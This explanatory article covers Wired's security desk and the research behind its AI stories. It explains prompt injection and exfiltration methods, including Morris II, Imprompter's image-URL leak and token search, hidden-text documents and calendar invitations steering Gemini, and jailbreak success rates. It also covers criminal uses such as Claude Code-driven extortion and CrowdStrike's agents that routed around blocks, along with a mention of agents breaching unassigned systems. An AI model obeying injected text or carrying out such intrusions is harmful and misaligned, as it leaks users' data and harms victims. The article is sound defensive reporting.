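# Wired's security desk and its reporting on AI vulnerabilities and misuse

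## Who covers AI security at Wired, and where do the stories come from?

Wired is an American technology magazine that began in 1993 and now belongs to the publisher Condé Nast. Its security desk covers hacking, surveillance, privacy and online crime, and since 2023 has also covered attacks on AI systems and crimes committed with AI. The desk's reporters include Andy Greenberg, Lily Hay Newman and Matt Burgess. This account of their work is based on the underlying research, statements from companies and agencies, and other writers' reporting, not on Wired's own text.

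### Threat Level, voting machines and a Jeep

Some of Wired's earlier security reporting ran on Threat Level, a blog that Ryan Singel founded with Kevin Poulsen, a convicted hacker turned journalist. Singel wrote about government monitoring, including AT&T's alleged part in warrantless surveillance by the National Security Agency, and left the magazine in 2012. Kim Zetter wrote for Wired for thirteen years, according to *About the Author*. Her series on the security problems of electronic voting machines won awards, and she wrote a book about Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program.

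On July 21, 2015, Greenberg reported that two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had taken control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while Greenberg was in it. *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles to prevent hacking* (Krisher, 2015) reported that they could control features including the car's speed, brakes, transmission, windshield wipers and radio. They got in through Uconnect, the entertainment system. Some of these systems were listening for connections on Sprint's mobile network, according to *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for software flaws. An attacker needed access to that network but did not need to be near the car. A flaw like this, which lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend, is called a vulnerability.

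Within three days Fiat Chrysler announced a recall. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2017) from FCA US, the company's American arm, gives the number of vehicles as 1,416,903.

Fiat Chrysler and its regulator had both learned of a potential vulnerability in the company's radios before Greenberg's article, which is commonly credited with the recall. FCA US (2015), in a chronology it filed that August, wrote that an outside party's test in January 2014 had found that a communications port, left open by mistake, accepted commands without checking who had sent them. Miller said that he and Valasek first told the company about their own research in October 2014. eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears* explained that this notice gave the company time to prepare a patch, though owners had to download it themselves or drive to a dealer for it. NHTSA (2015),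 the federal road safety regulator, recorded that it received the researchers' report on July 20, the day before Greenberg's story. FCA US (2015) wrote in an earlier chronology that the regulator asked for a recall on July 21. Two days later, a company committee decided that the vulnerability did not count as a defect, but the company recalled the vehicles anyway.

Nine months of private warning had produced a patch that owners had to get themselves, and the recall came only once the story was public and a regulator was involved. The record doesn't show what the regulator would have done with the researchers' report alone. Senators also introduced a bill on car hacking the day the story appeared, so work on the bill must have begun before publication. Claims that a security story changed the law are worth checking against the dates in this way.

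Miller and Valasek had made a proof of concept, which is a demonstration by researchers that an attack works, without using it against real victims. They owned the Jeep. Security people say an attack is "in the wild" once someone has used it against real victims, and Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no such case. Coordinated disclosure means telling a vendor about a flaw and allowing time for a fix before making the flaw public.

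### The desk now

Katie Drummond, who came from Vice in August 2023, is Wired's global editorial director. Andrew Couts ran security coverage as of June 2024. Wired had hired him from the technology site Gizmodo to oversee the desk, Talking Biz News reported, and Drummond then created a broader job for him, senior editor for security and investigations. In that job he would also run investigative projects with editors across the newsroom and work with outside news organizations, according to her memo, reprinted in *Wired announces editorial promotions* (Roush, 2024). Couts was to report to Tim Marchman, who was senior director of science, politics and security in June 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *No Fanboys Need Apply*. Security therefore shares a director with politics, the beat that produced Wired's best-known recent scoops.

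Greenberg is a senior writer who has covered hackers, surveillance and privacy for more than fifteen years, according to his author page at the publisher Hachette. His book *Sandworm* follows a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence through its attacks on Ukraine, and *Tracers in the Dark* is about investigators who track criminals through their cryptocurrency payments. The books and the excerpts that Wired ran have won two Gerald Loeb awards, which honor business and financial reporting.

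Burgess joined the desk as a senior writer in October 2021, after several editing jobs at the magazine (Ahmed, 2021, *Burgess to become Wired senior writer*). He lives in London, covers information security, privacy and European data regulation, and has written a guide to freedom-of-information requests for British journalists. Newman describes herself on the social network Mastodon as a security reporter for Wired. She also lists a number there for Signal, an encrypted messaging app, which gives people with something to leak a way to contact her.

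Wired's whole newsroom has about 120 editorial staff worldwide, according to *Wired pulls plug on UK print edition* (Tobitt, 2026). Seven journalists, none of them in a security post, left the London office at the end of 2025. They included the UK editor-in-chief, Greg Williams, and the science and features editors. Two other posts had already gone unfilled that year, so the London team shrank by about half.

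Wired told Tobitt that it added more than 200,000 paying subscribers in 2025 and that US subscription revenue rose 24%. But an outside estimate put visits to its website at 14.5 million in February 2026, down 32% in a year. Drummond said in September 2026 that she was "very comfortable" with a smaller audience so long as it was loyal (Roush, 2026, *Wired launches a new global app*). The work she credited for the subscription growth included reporting on Elon Musk's cuts to the US government, immigration raids, Jeffrey Epstein, Meta and the bidding war for AI talent. She named no story about hacking, so the growth shouldn't be read as support for security coverage in particular.

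Plenty of Wired's AI coverage comes from outside the security desk. Drummond treats politics, security and business as separate sections, and business got its own senior director in November 2026, as Roush (2026) reported in *Wired hires Bloomberg’s Greenfield as senior director*. Will Knight, who covers AI research and the companies that do it, is not part of the security desk. Roughly, the desk covers attacks on AI systems and their use to do harm, while other writers cover new models' abilities and laboratories' finances. These areas overlap, since a trick that defeats a chatbot's safety training is news to both sorts of reporter, so a Wired story about AI security may not come from the security desk.

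### What counts as an attack on an AI system

Most of the AI systems in these stories are language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce a fitting reply to any text they receive. Developers add guardrails, which are the training, filters and rules meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

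Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, although people often confuse the two. In prompt injection, text given to a model works as an instruction and overrides what the model was meant to do. Suppose a shoe shop sets up a chatbot to answer questions about sizes. A customer tells it to forget about shoes and write a limerick about cheese, and it does. The customer's instruction has overridden the shop's, but this isn't a jailbreak because no developer trained the model to refuse limericks.

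In indirect prompt injection, the hostile text is in material that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a document. For example, the owner of a recipe page could add a line in pale type telling any AI reader to finish with the word "pineapple". When someone makes an ordinary request for a summary of the page, the assistant ends its summary with "pineapple", and the user may never notice the added line. This can happen because the model processes the request and the page as one run of text and can't reliably tell which parts it should follow.

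The stakes are higher with AI agents, which are models that act over many steps through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) described agents with access to a user's computer, files and online services, and warned that they were "blurring the lines between data and code". If an agent can both read and send messages, someone could influence what it sends by writing a message that it reads.

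One more term belongs to the crime stories. A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or voice that imitates a real person.

### Four routes to a story

The desk's AI security stories come from four main sources: researchers' demonstrations, exposed databases or leaks, companies' reports of misuse, and the desk's own investigations. The source of a story matters because it affects what an outsider can check and who benefits from the attention.

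The Jeep story came from a research demonstration and was timed to Black Hat, a large security conference where Miller and Valasek were due to present the full details on August 5, about two weeks after the article. Demonstrations are the easiest kind of story to check. The researchers usually publish their method, other specialists can try it, and a vendor that issues a patch has more or less conceded that the flaw is real. For the Jeep, the CERT Coordination Center also published a severity score, 8.5 out of 10, along with the fix. AI demonstrations are harder to check because a model can respond differently to the same input, and its developer can change it overnight. A failed repeat therefore proves little, and a success rate over many attempts is better evidence than one striking success.

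A demonstration cannot show how likely the attack is in ordinary life. James Carder, the security chief at the firm LogRhythm, told Krisher that the Jeep flaw put "1.4 million lives on the line", but also said that the odds of anyone hacking an average person's car were slim. Both remarks are defensible, but only the first makes a headline. Wired gets the story first, the researchers gain an audience for their talk, and their employer gains customers if it sells security products.

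Leaks let reporters examine source material directly. In September, Whittaker (2026) described in *this week in security* how hackers took a camera made by Flock, a license plate reader company, copied its software and gave it to DDoSecrets, a site that publishes leaked material. DDoSecrets passed copies to Wired and the technology site 404 Media. Technical examinations revealed keys written directly into the software, so anyone with a copy also has the keys. Two newsrooms with the same files can catch each other's errors. Readers without the files still have to trust someone else's reading of them, and the leaker has chosen what to hand over, perhaps because of a grudge or a political cause.

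Exposed databases are more mundane. A company leaves records open to the internet, and someone finds them. The finder can show samples, and the company can confirm they are its own. Once the company secures the database, nobody else can inspect it, and it may never become clear who else found the records earlier. The finder is often a security firm, which gets its name in the article.

Company threat reports, which are published accounts of attacks or misuse a company says it has detected, are much harder to check because the best evidence is usually in logs that only the company can read. Outsiders can check parts of these accounts by asking whether a victim confirms the break-in, whether prosecutors bring a case, or whether another firm has seen the same malicious code. AI developers have an unusual interest in publishing these reports, since describing how criminals misused a model shows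 the developer's vigilance and also advertises the model's capabilities.

Other security writers are alert to such motives. Whittaker called talk of AI catastrophe a "really convenient excuse" for AI companies to slow down while they were losing money. The same item mentioned a string of incidents in which AI models had breached other companies. A company can profit from a true warning, so the motive is a reason to look for outside evidence, not to dismiss the report.

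Finally, the desk can find its own stories, which was part of the purpose of Couts's job. Readers can check these investigations only as far as the reporters publish their documents, data and methods, and they have to take anonymous sources on trust. A partner newsroom makes a story easier to trust because it has its own reputation to lose. Wired benefits most from the publicity. Drummond told Tobitt that Wired should tell stories "before anyone knows there's a story to tell", and that in security this means scoops. On the day a scoop appears, readers have no second report to compare it with. They may be able to check it later if a company answers in detail, an agency acts or a rival repeats the work.

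## What has the desk reported about attacks on AI systems, and what did the research show?

Prompt injection exploits a weakness older than AI. The May 2024 Schneier on Security essay *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* compares it to a trick on AT&T pay phones in the 1960s. A caller who played a 2,600 Hz tone got free calls, because the network carried commands on the same line as people's voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the trick kept working until AT&T moved commands to a separate channel in the 1980s.

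Databases had the same problem with SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a box meant for, say, a surname. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from what the user types, so that the database never treats the user's text as a command.

A language model receives instructions and documents as one run of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts priority, but this only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the wrong part. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini this way in July 2024. Within days, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that the training made little difference to common attacks, according to *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Developers also can't isolate a document completely, because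 an assistant's summary has to depend on the document's contents. They can block any one attack once they know about it, but according to Schneier on Security, there is "no way to block them as a class".

### From hidden text to an email worm

Until 2023, most people thought of prompt injection as something a user did to a chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named indirect prompt injection and showed it working on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Bing's sidebar in the Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open, and it followed instructions hidden from the user on that page. The researchers also attacked code-completion tools and some applications they had built on GPT-4.

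These were proofs of concept, supported by worked examples, not success rates. The paper has lasted because it listed attacks that might come next: an email assistant could leak its owner's messages, someone could trick users into pasting in a hostile prompt themselves, and hostile text could spread from inbox to inbox as a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next.

A year later another group, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, built the worm. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), they named it Morris II, after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. They gave the study exclusively to Wired, according to IT Brew's *AI worms demonstrate new kind of cyberattack* (2024), and Nassi told the magazine that the worm made possible "a new kind of cyberattack that hasn't been seen before".

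The target was an email assistant that drafts replies by looking up related messages in the user's inbox and passing them to a language model. The attacker sends an email whose text gets the model to copy that text into its reply, along with private details from the other messages. The assistant stores the email. When a later message causes the assistant to look up that email, the reply carries the hostile text and the stolen details to the next person, whose assistant stores it in turn, without anyone having to click on anything. In a second version, an altered picture led the model to forward a drone maker's Cyber Monday advertisement that it had previously classed as spam.

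The researchers did all of this in a laboratory, using their own email program and virtual machines on their laptops as the victims. They tested Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, an open model that can read images. How well the worm spread depended on how many old emails the assistant looked up. In one set of runs with 35 to 50 emails per lookup, it copied itself and leaked data between 0% and 30% of the time. A later version of the study used 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

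The group reported its findings to OpenAI and Google, although it mainly blamed "bad architecture design" in the applications built on their models. PC Gamer's *An AI worm has been developed* reported that OpenAI said it was making its systems "more resilient", so there was no single flaw to patch. An assistant that asks before it sends anything would at least give the user a chance to stop the worm.

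James McQuiggan of the security training firm KnowBe4 told IT Brew that a proof of concept "means the cybercriminals are already doing it", but offered no evidence. PC Gamer noted that nobody had yet seen the worm in the wild. In August 2026, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* still treated the work only as proof of feasibility.

### Imprompter, step by step

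In October 2024 Burgess wrote about an attack that uses a prompt that looks like gibberish. Suppose a job hunter finds such a prompt on a sharing site, where it is said to polish cover letters, and pastes it into a chatbot with their letter. The chatbot sends the applicant's name, phone number and email address to a stranger, and the applicant sees only a blank reply. Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Imprompter*, made this work on two commercial chatbots.

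The attack leaks personal details through the web address of an image. When a chatbot's reply includes an image address, the user's browser fetches the image automatically. An address can contain almost any text, so the hostile prompt gets the model to write the personal details into the address of an image on the attacker's server. When the browser requests the image, the server records the details. The image is one transparent pixel, so the user sees nothing.

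To disguise the prompt, the researchers started with an ordinary English instruction and had a program swap its tokens, keeping the swaps that lowered this score:

L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log P(yⱼ | cⱼ, x)

Here x is the prompt, cⱼ is one of n sample conversations, and yⱼ is the exact output the attacker wants for that conversation. A low score means the model is likely to produce the wanted output. The researchers added a second term that gave extra weight to the fixed opening of the image command, because one wrong character there would break it. They could also bar English words from the search, which pushed the result toward a jumble of other languages and symbols. Most searches took less than a day.

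A search like this needs the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which companies often keep private. So the researchers ran it on downloadable models from the same families as the products, then tried the results on the products. They used Mistral Nemo for Mistral's LeChat and GLM-4-9B for the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM. They also attacked Llama 3.1, but in their own agent, because Meta's assistant removed any web address the model wrote.

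For the test on personal data, the researchers took 49 real conversations about job, visa and similar applications and replaced the blanked-out details with invented ones. They used 24 of the conversations to develop the prompts and the other 25 to test them.

| Target and prompt | Working image address | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo (downloaded), disguised | 100% | 79.8% | 47.0% |
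| LeChat, disguised | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
| LeChat, plain English | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% |
| ChatGLM, first disguised prompt | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGLM, second disguised prompt | 92% | 34.7% | 63.0% |
| ChatGLM, plain English | 40% | 89.1% | 48.1% |

Precision is the share of leaked items that were personal details. Recall is the share of a conversation's personal details that leaked. Both exclude conversations in which the model failed to produce a working address.

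The paper's abstract gives the attack on LeChat "a nearly 80% success rate", a figure Cluley (2024) repeated in *AI chatbots can be tricked by hackers into stealing your data*. The figure matches the precision on the downloaded model, but it gives the wrong idea of what happened on LeChat. Every attack there worked, and LeChat leaked roughly three of the about seven personal details in each test conversation, which is still a bad leak.

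On LeChat, the plain-English instruction leaked slightly more than the disguised version when it worked, but it worked less than half the time. If failures count as zero, the plain instruction leaked about 21% of the details and the disguised version about 41%. The search that disguised the attack therefore also made it more reliable. These figures are rough, because they come from 25 conversations with one attempt at each.

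Xiaohan Fu, the lead author, told Wired, "We hide the goal of the attack in plain sight." The researchers told Mistral about the flaw on September 9, 2024. The company rated it medium severity and four days later stopped LeChat from displaying outside images, which the researchers confirmed closed the leak. According to Cluley, ChatGLM's team learned of the flaw on September 18 and replied on October 18 that it had begun work. Cluley also found no evidence that criminals had used the technique.

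Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, linked to Burgess's story and identified the disguise as the new part. The image leak was already known, and his blog had logged it that year in GitHub Copilot Chat and Google AI Studio. He thought every chat product should lock down images as Mistral now had. But according to *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data*, the security firm PromptArmor reported the same hole in HuggingChat, a chatbot from the AI company Hugging Face, in December 2025 and went public after getting no reply.

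### A document and a calendar invitation

By the August 2025 Black Hat conference, chatbots could connect to people's files and homes. OpenAI had added Connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as Google Drive, and Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* described an attack through them. Tangermann noted in *It’s Staggeringly Easy for Hackers to Trick ChatGPT* that Wired covered it.

The attacker shares a document containing white text in a one-point font. When the victim asks for something harmless, such as a summary of a meeting, ChatGPT reads the hidden text, searches the Drive for API keys (passwords that programs use) and sends them out inside a web address. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* called the attack a proof of concept and noted that it could extract small amounts of data but not whole documents. API keys are short enough to steal this way,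 however, and may give the attacker access to much more data. OpenAI quickly patched the route that Zenity had shown.

The calendar attack came from two of the Morris II researchers and a colleague at the security firm SafeBreach. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put hostile text in emails, shared documents and calendar invitations, then asked Google's Gemini ordinary questions about them. They filmed 14 attacks. In some, Gemini deleted calendar events or leaked emails. In others, it opened the windows of an apartment, turned on the boiler or started a Zoom call that showed the user on video. Unlike the Morris II attacks, these targeted a product that the public was using, but the researchers attacked only their own accounts.

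The researchers rated 73% of the threats as high to critical, on a scale adapted from car security. The impact score reflects the worst of four kinds of harm, so opening a window counts as severe because a burglar might climb in. The likelihood score averages six scores, for equipment, expertise, timing, knowledge of the target, preparation and what the victim has to do. None of the six measures how often Gemini follows the attacker's instructions, or whether anyone is trying this on real people. The 73% figure is therefore good evidence that the attacks took little effort and could do harm, but not of how likely anyone is to become a victim.

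Google learned of the attacks on February 22, 2025 and asked for 90 days. It then added confirmation requests before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and filters for injected instructions. Its statement thanked the researchers but called the techniques "theoretical", although the attacks are on video. Nassi and colleagues wrote that they hoped to do for language models what the 2015 Jeep hack had done for cars. They estimated that defenses like Google's would reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

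### Fifty prompts for DeepSeek

The desk's DeepSeek story covered a jailbreaking test by researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. In January 2025 they used 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, in an automated attack on R1, the new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 blocked none of the prompts. The attack succeeded 96% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86% against GPT-4o, 64% against Gemini 1.5 Pro, 36% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26% against OpenAI's o1-preview.

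The headline featured the 100% attack success rate, but Llama resisted only two more of the 50 prompts. With a sample that small, a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate of about 93%, so the test can't reliably distinguish the two models, though it does distinguish both from o1-preview. A single percentage also counts every success equally, whether the answer was dangerous, wrong or available from a search engine, and it depends on how hard the attacker tried. Cisco also sells products that protect AI systems. The results are now out of date because newer models have replaced all six.

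### Passwords and open databases

Some of the largest data exposures involving AI products required no deceptive prompts. In July 2025 Wired reported that the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry had got into McHire, the site where McDonald's applicants chat with a hiring bot made by Paradox.ai. They used an old test account whose username and password were both "123456". They could then call up other applicants' records, which included names, email addresses and phone numbers, by changing an ID number. The numbers ran to about 64 million, which indicates how many records were accessible rather than how many were stolen. Carroll and Curry opened only a few.

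Krebs on Security then reported a second, less forgivable lapse than the forgotten test account. Malware had stolen hundreds of passwords, many of them weak and reused, from the computer of a Paradox employee in Vietnam.

AI coding tools have also led to ordinary security failures, because they let people publish an app without knowing how to secure its database. In spring 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for the coding company Replit, checked 1,645 apps made with its rival Lovable and found that 170 let outsiders read users' data. Replit stood to gain from the finding, but anyone could repeat the check. The flaw also had a well-understood fix, which was to set rules for who may read which records, while prompt injection has no equivalent fix.

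### Prompt injection in 2026

Vendors have made more progress in limiting what a fooled model can do than in preventing people from fooling it. OpenAI has published a paper on its defenses against data leaks through web addresses, the route that both Imprompter and the poisoned document used. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* welcomed the paper, but pointed out that it makes no claims about indirect prompt injection itself, and that defenses don't protect products whose developers haven't adopted them.

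Such fixes can also take weeks. Researchers at the security firm Radware told OpenAI on June 18, 2025 that a hostile email could make ChatGPT leak personal data. The repair took about six weeks, and OpenAI did not mark the problem as resolved until September 3, according to heise online's *ShadowLeak*.

Anthropic designed Claude's web-fetching tool to prevent such leaks, and Willison had admired the design, but in 2026 Ayush Paul found a way around its protections, as Willison reported in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*. The attacks have also grown longer. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) breaks them into stages, as security teams do with conventional malware, and counts five in the calendar attack. It also describes AgentHopper, a demonstration worm that spreads between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories.

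Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. OpenAI said much the same that month about its Atlas browser. The British agency advised designing systems on the assumption that someone will eventually fool the model, and restricting what the model can reach when that happens.

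## What has the desk reported about criminals who use AI, and how strong was the evidence?

Researchers tested most prompt injection attacks only on their own accounts and machines. Crimes involving AI have real victims, but outsiders rarely see how much of the work the AI did.

### Chatbots for criminals

In the summer of 2023 Burgess reported on WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots that sellers advertised on criminal forums as ChatGPT without the guardrails. The security firm SlashNext had tested WormGPT by asking it for an email that would press an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". That judgment was based on one email, and SlashNext's write-up, *WormGPT* (Kelley, 2023), ended by offering a demonstration of the firm's own product for stopping such emails.

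There was even less evidence for FraudGPT. Its creator had published a video of it writing a scam email, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *cybercriminals now touting criminal artificial intelligence* (2023). Some researchers suspected that both products were meant to cheat the criminals who bought them.

WormGPT, at least, was real. Krebs on Security (2023) traced it to a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who said that roughly 200 customers had paid for it and that it ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that was much weaker than ChatGPT. He said anyone who tried it would see "no difference from any other uncensored AI". Some customers wanted help with ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays. He had begun to block that subject and several others, but he was still telling forum members that WormGPT could write malware that most antivirus programs would miss.

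The academic study *Malla* (2024) confirms that there was a market for criminal chatbot services. It found 25 listings on nine underground markets and forums between April and October 2023, with WormGPT at €109 a month and FraudGPT at €90. The source code of three services contained jailbreak prompts, so some buyers were paying for a way around another company's guardrails. In June 2025, after the original WormGPT was gone, the security firm Cato Networks found newer bots using its name that ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral.

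*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of the cybercrime underground, concluded that "the reality is prosaic". Criminals had taken up AI for click fraud, low-profit passive income schemes and the logistics of larger operations. AI wasn't giving beginners expert skills, partly because they already relied on ready-made scripts. AI coding tools had spread through the underground by 2026, but only people who could already program used them well. A study like this can miss criminals who keep to themselves, but it is better evidence about ordinary cybercrime than a seller's advertisement.

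### Fake faces and scam compounds

In April 2024 Burgess reported that some of the Yahoo Boys, a loose collection of fraudsters, many of them in Nigeria, were using live face-swapping software on video calls in romance scams. Such a call used to be a reasonable way to check that someone met online was real. The evidence included videos that the scammers had posted themselves, which David Maimon, a criminologist at Georgia State University, had been collecting. The videos are good evidence that the face swap could hold up during a conversation, but they don't show how often scammers used it or how many victims would have paid without it.

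That October, Hong Kong police announced the arrest of 27 people over a romance and investment scam that used deepfakes and took about $46 million from victims across Asia. Police evidence is stronger than a scammer's video, but the $46 million includes losses from the whole scheme, including its fake investment platform, not just from the deepfakes.

The same caution applies to the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, where gangs hold people, many of them trafficked, and force them to defraud strangers. The desk covered an October 2024 report by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, which estimated that scams of all kinds had cost victims in East and Southeast Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. The report also found that mentions of deepfakes had risen by more than 600% on the criminal channels and markets the office monitored, but many of these mentions were advertising,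 and the figure doesn't measure how often criminals used deepfakes.

Testimony is more useful for learning how workers actually used AI. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who had been held in a compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border, told Reuters in 2025 that workers there routinely used ChatGPT to write messages to American real estate agents. A chatbot is clearly useful for making people write to strangers in a foreign language all day, and it doesn't have to be one built for crime.

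### "Nudify" bots and sites

Burgess has also reported for years on "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake sexual images without their consent. In October 2024 Burgess counted at least 50 such bots on the messaging app Telegram, with more than four million combined monthly users. The user counts came from Telegram's own pages, so they are easy to check, but a person who used three bots would be counted three times. Telegram removed the bots after Wired asked about them.

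Burgess's July 2025 story on nudify websites relied on research by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Indicator examined 85 sites and found that they had drawn an average of 18.5 million visitors a month over the previous six months. It estimated that the sites might be making up to $36 million a year. The visitor figure comes from outside measurements of web traffic. The revenue figure is weaker because it also depends on guesses about how many visitors pay. Indicator also found that 62 of the sites used hosting or delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare, and that 54 let people sign in through Google. Anyone with some technical knowledge could confirm these findings, which gave the companies specific claims to answer.

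Some evidence was more direct. In March 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler described an open database that appeared to belong to GenNomis, a South Korean image generator. It held more than 93,000 images and text files, including sexual depictions of children. The output itself was exposed online, so no one had to infer abuse from traffic. The company closed off the database after Fowler wrote to it, and its website later went offline.

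San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024, two months before the Telegram story, and said the sites had received 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer reachable from California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000. Meta sued the company behind an app called CrushAI that month, after Indicator's co-founder Alexios Mantzarlis had found thousands of its ads on Meta's platforms.

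The federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It also gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. The act mostly doesn't cover sites that only make the images, because it is aimed at publication.

Of the crimes the desk has connected with AI, this one has the best evidence. The services advertise openly, AI plainly makes them possible, and there are lawsuits and a settlement that don't rely on a security firm's claims.

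### The week of "AI ransomware"

On August 26, 2025, the Slovak security firm ESET announced PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock carried prompts for gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable OpenAI model, which wrote new scripts to search a victim's files, copy them and encrypt them, whereas most ransomware carries finished code. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The firm had seen no victims and said the program looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work.

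ESET's guess was right. Researchers at New York University had built the program for a study of ransomware run by a language model, and uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. ESET added this to its announcement about a week later. In the researchers' tests, the model picked out between 63% and 96% of the sensitive files, depending on the kind of machine. A complete attack used about 23,000 tokens, which would cost roughly 70 cents at commercial prices. The university said the prototype would not work outside the laboratory.

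On August 27, the day after ESET's announcement, Anthropic published a threat report on a case that, unlike ESET's, had victims. A criminal had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude helped break into networks, collect passwords and decide which data to steal. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic said it had banned the accounts and passed technical details to the authorities.

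But the criminal threatened to publish the stolen data and didn't encrypt anything, so this was extortion rather than ransomware in the usual sense. The same report described a third case, in which someone in Britain used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. That malware did encrypt files, but a person sold it as a finished product, and Anthropic listed no victims.

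Wired covered ESET's and Anthropic's findings together that week and presented them as the arrival of AI-generated ransomware, but the three cases showed different things. PromptLock is good evidence that a model can run a ransomware attack cheaply in a laboratory, but it isn't evidence that criminals were doing so. Anthropic's main case is evidence that a criminal used an agent for nearly every step of real extortion, though only Anthropic could read the logs and it named none of the 17 organizations. The British case, the least dramatic of the three, comes closest to what most people would understand by "AI-generated ransomware."

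### Four groups and their open servers

By October 2026 the desk was reporting on several groups that were using AI agents. The security firm CrowdStrike had found four previously unknown groups that used Anthropic's Claude and DeepSeek's models in attacks between May and August. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) quoted CrowdStrike's report on campaigns in which "AI agents make decisions and execute commands".

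Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), an account of the Wired story, explained that all four groups had carelessly left the servers that ran their AI tools open to the internet. This let CrowdStrike's researchers see what the groups were doing and which models they used, which is much better evidence than guessing from the style of some malicious code that an AI wrote it. But the sample consists only of groups that left their servers exposed, and more careful attackers may work differently.

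The information about the victims below comes from Bot Mutiny and from Lagonsin (2026), *CrowdStrike finds AI agents running autonomous cyberattacks*. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and guides it through a task.

| Group's language | Harness | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and English | Sophisticated | At least 15 health care organizations in Argentina; medical records stolen from at least one |
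| Chinese | Sophisticated | Government bodies in Brazil and Colombia; private firms targeted in Brazil and the US |
| Russian | Simple | A US vendor of customer-management software; other targets in several countries |
| Indonesian | Simple | Several Indonesian government domains, one in Bangladesh and some private organizations |

Only the first row has anything close to a total. "Targeted" is weaker than "compromised", and the difference is easily lost in a headline.

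The agents did some of the work that a skilled intruder would do. When an agent was blocked at one Argentine health care organization, it tried another route through a database server and reached the machine that controls the network's accounts. Lagonsin reported that this took about 20 minutes with no further human guidance. In another session, an agent given a single human prompt took 12.5 minutes to get from one victim's network into a second victim's and map it. At a Russian organization, an agent chained several weaknesses together and reached 726 customer databases.

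Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, gave Wired some reasons not to read too much into this. The groups relied on speed and volume to attack common weaknesses that the victims could have fixed, and they used no new exploits. In almost all cases they used older models. Humans also did some of the early probing before having the AI carry out the hacking at scale. In the Chinese-speaking group, a person chose the course of action before the agent attacked. People directed these crimes, unlike the incidents in which agents have broken into systems that nobody told them to attack.

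All four groups got past the models' guardrails. Anthropic did not comment before Wired published, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

The two groups with simple harnesses still broke into "numerous organizations", and CrowdStrike argued that the main limit on such campaigns is now the cost of running the models, not the difficulty of the engineering. That seems to conflict with *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which found that AI had done little for the unskilled. Both could be right, because the forum study describes what was typical up to early 2026, while CrowdStrike describes four groups, all of them successful, from the following summer. Those four cases show that attackers with modest skills can succeed, but not how many others tried and failed.

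The company's figures on growth are harder to use. It counted an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025, but Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* noted that the attackers were mostly improving old methods. CrowdStrike also recorded three times as many intrusions by agents in the second half of 2026, up to October, as in the first half. That increase would matter much less if it started from five cases than from five hundred, and the count would also rise if the company had only recently started looking for agents.

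### Firms with something to sell

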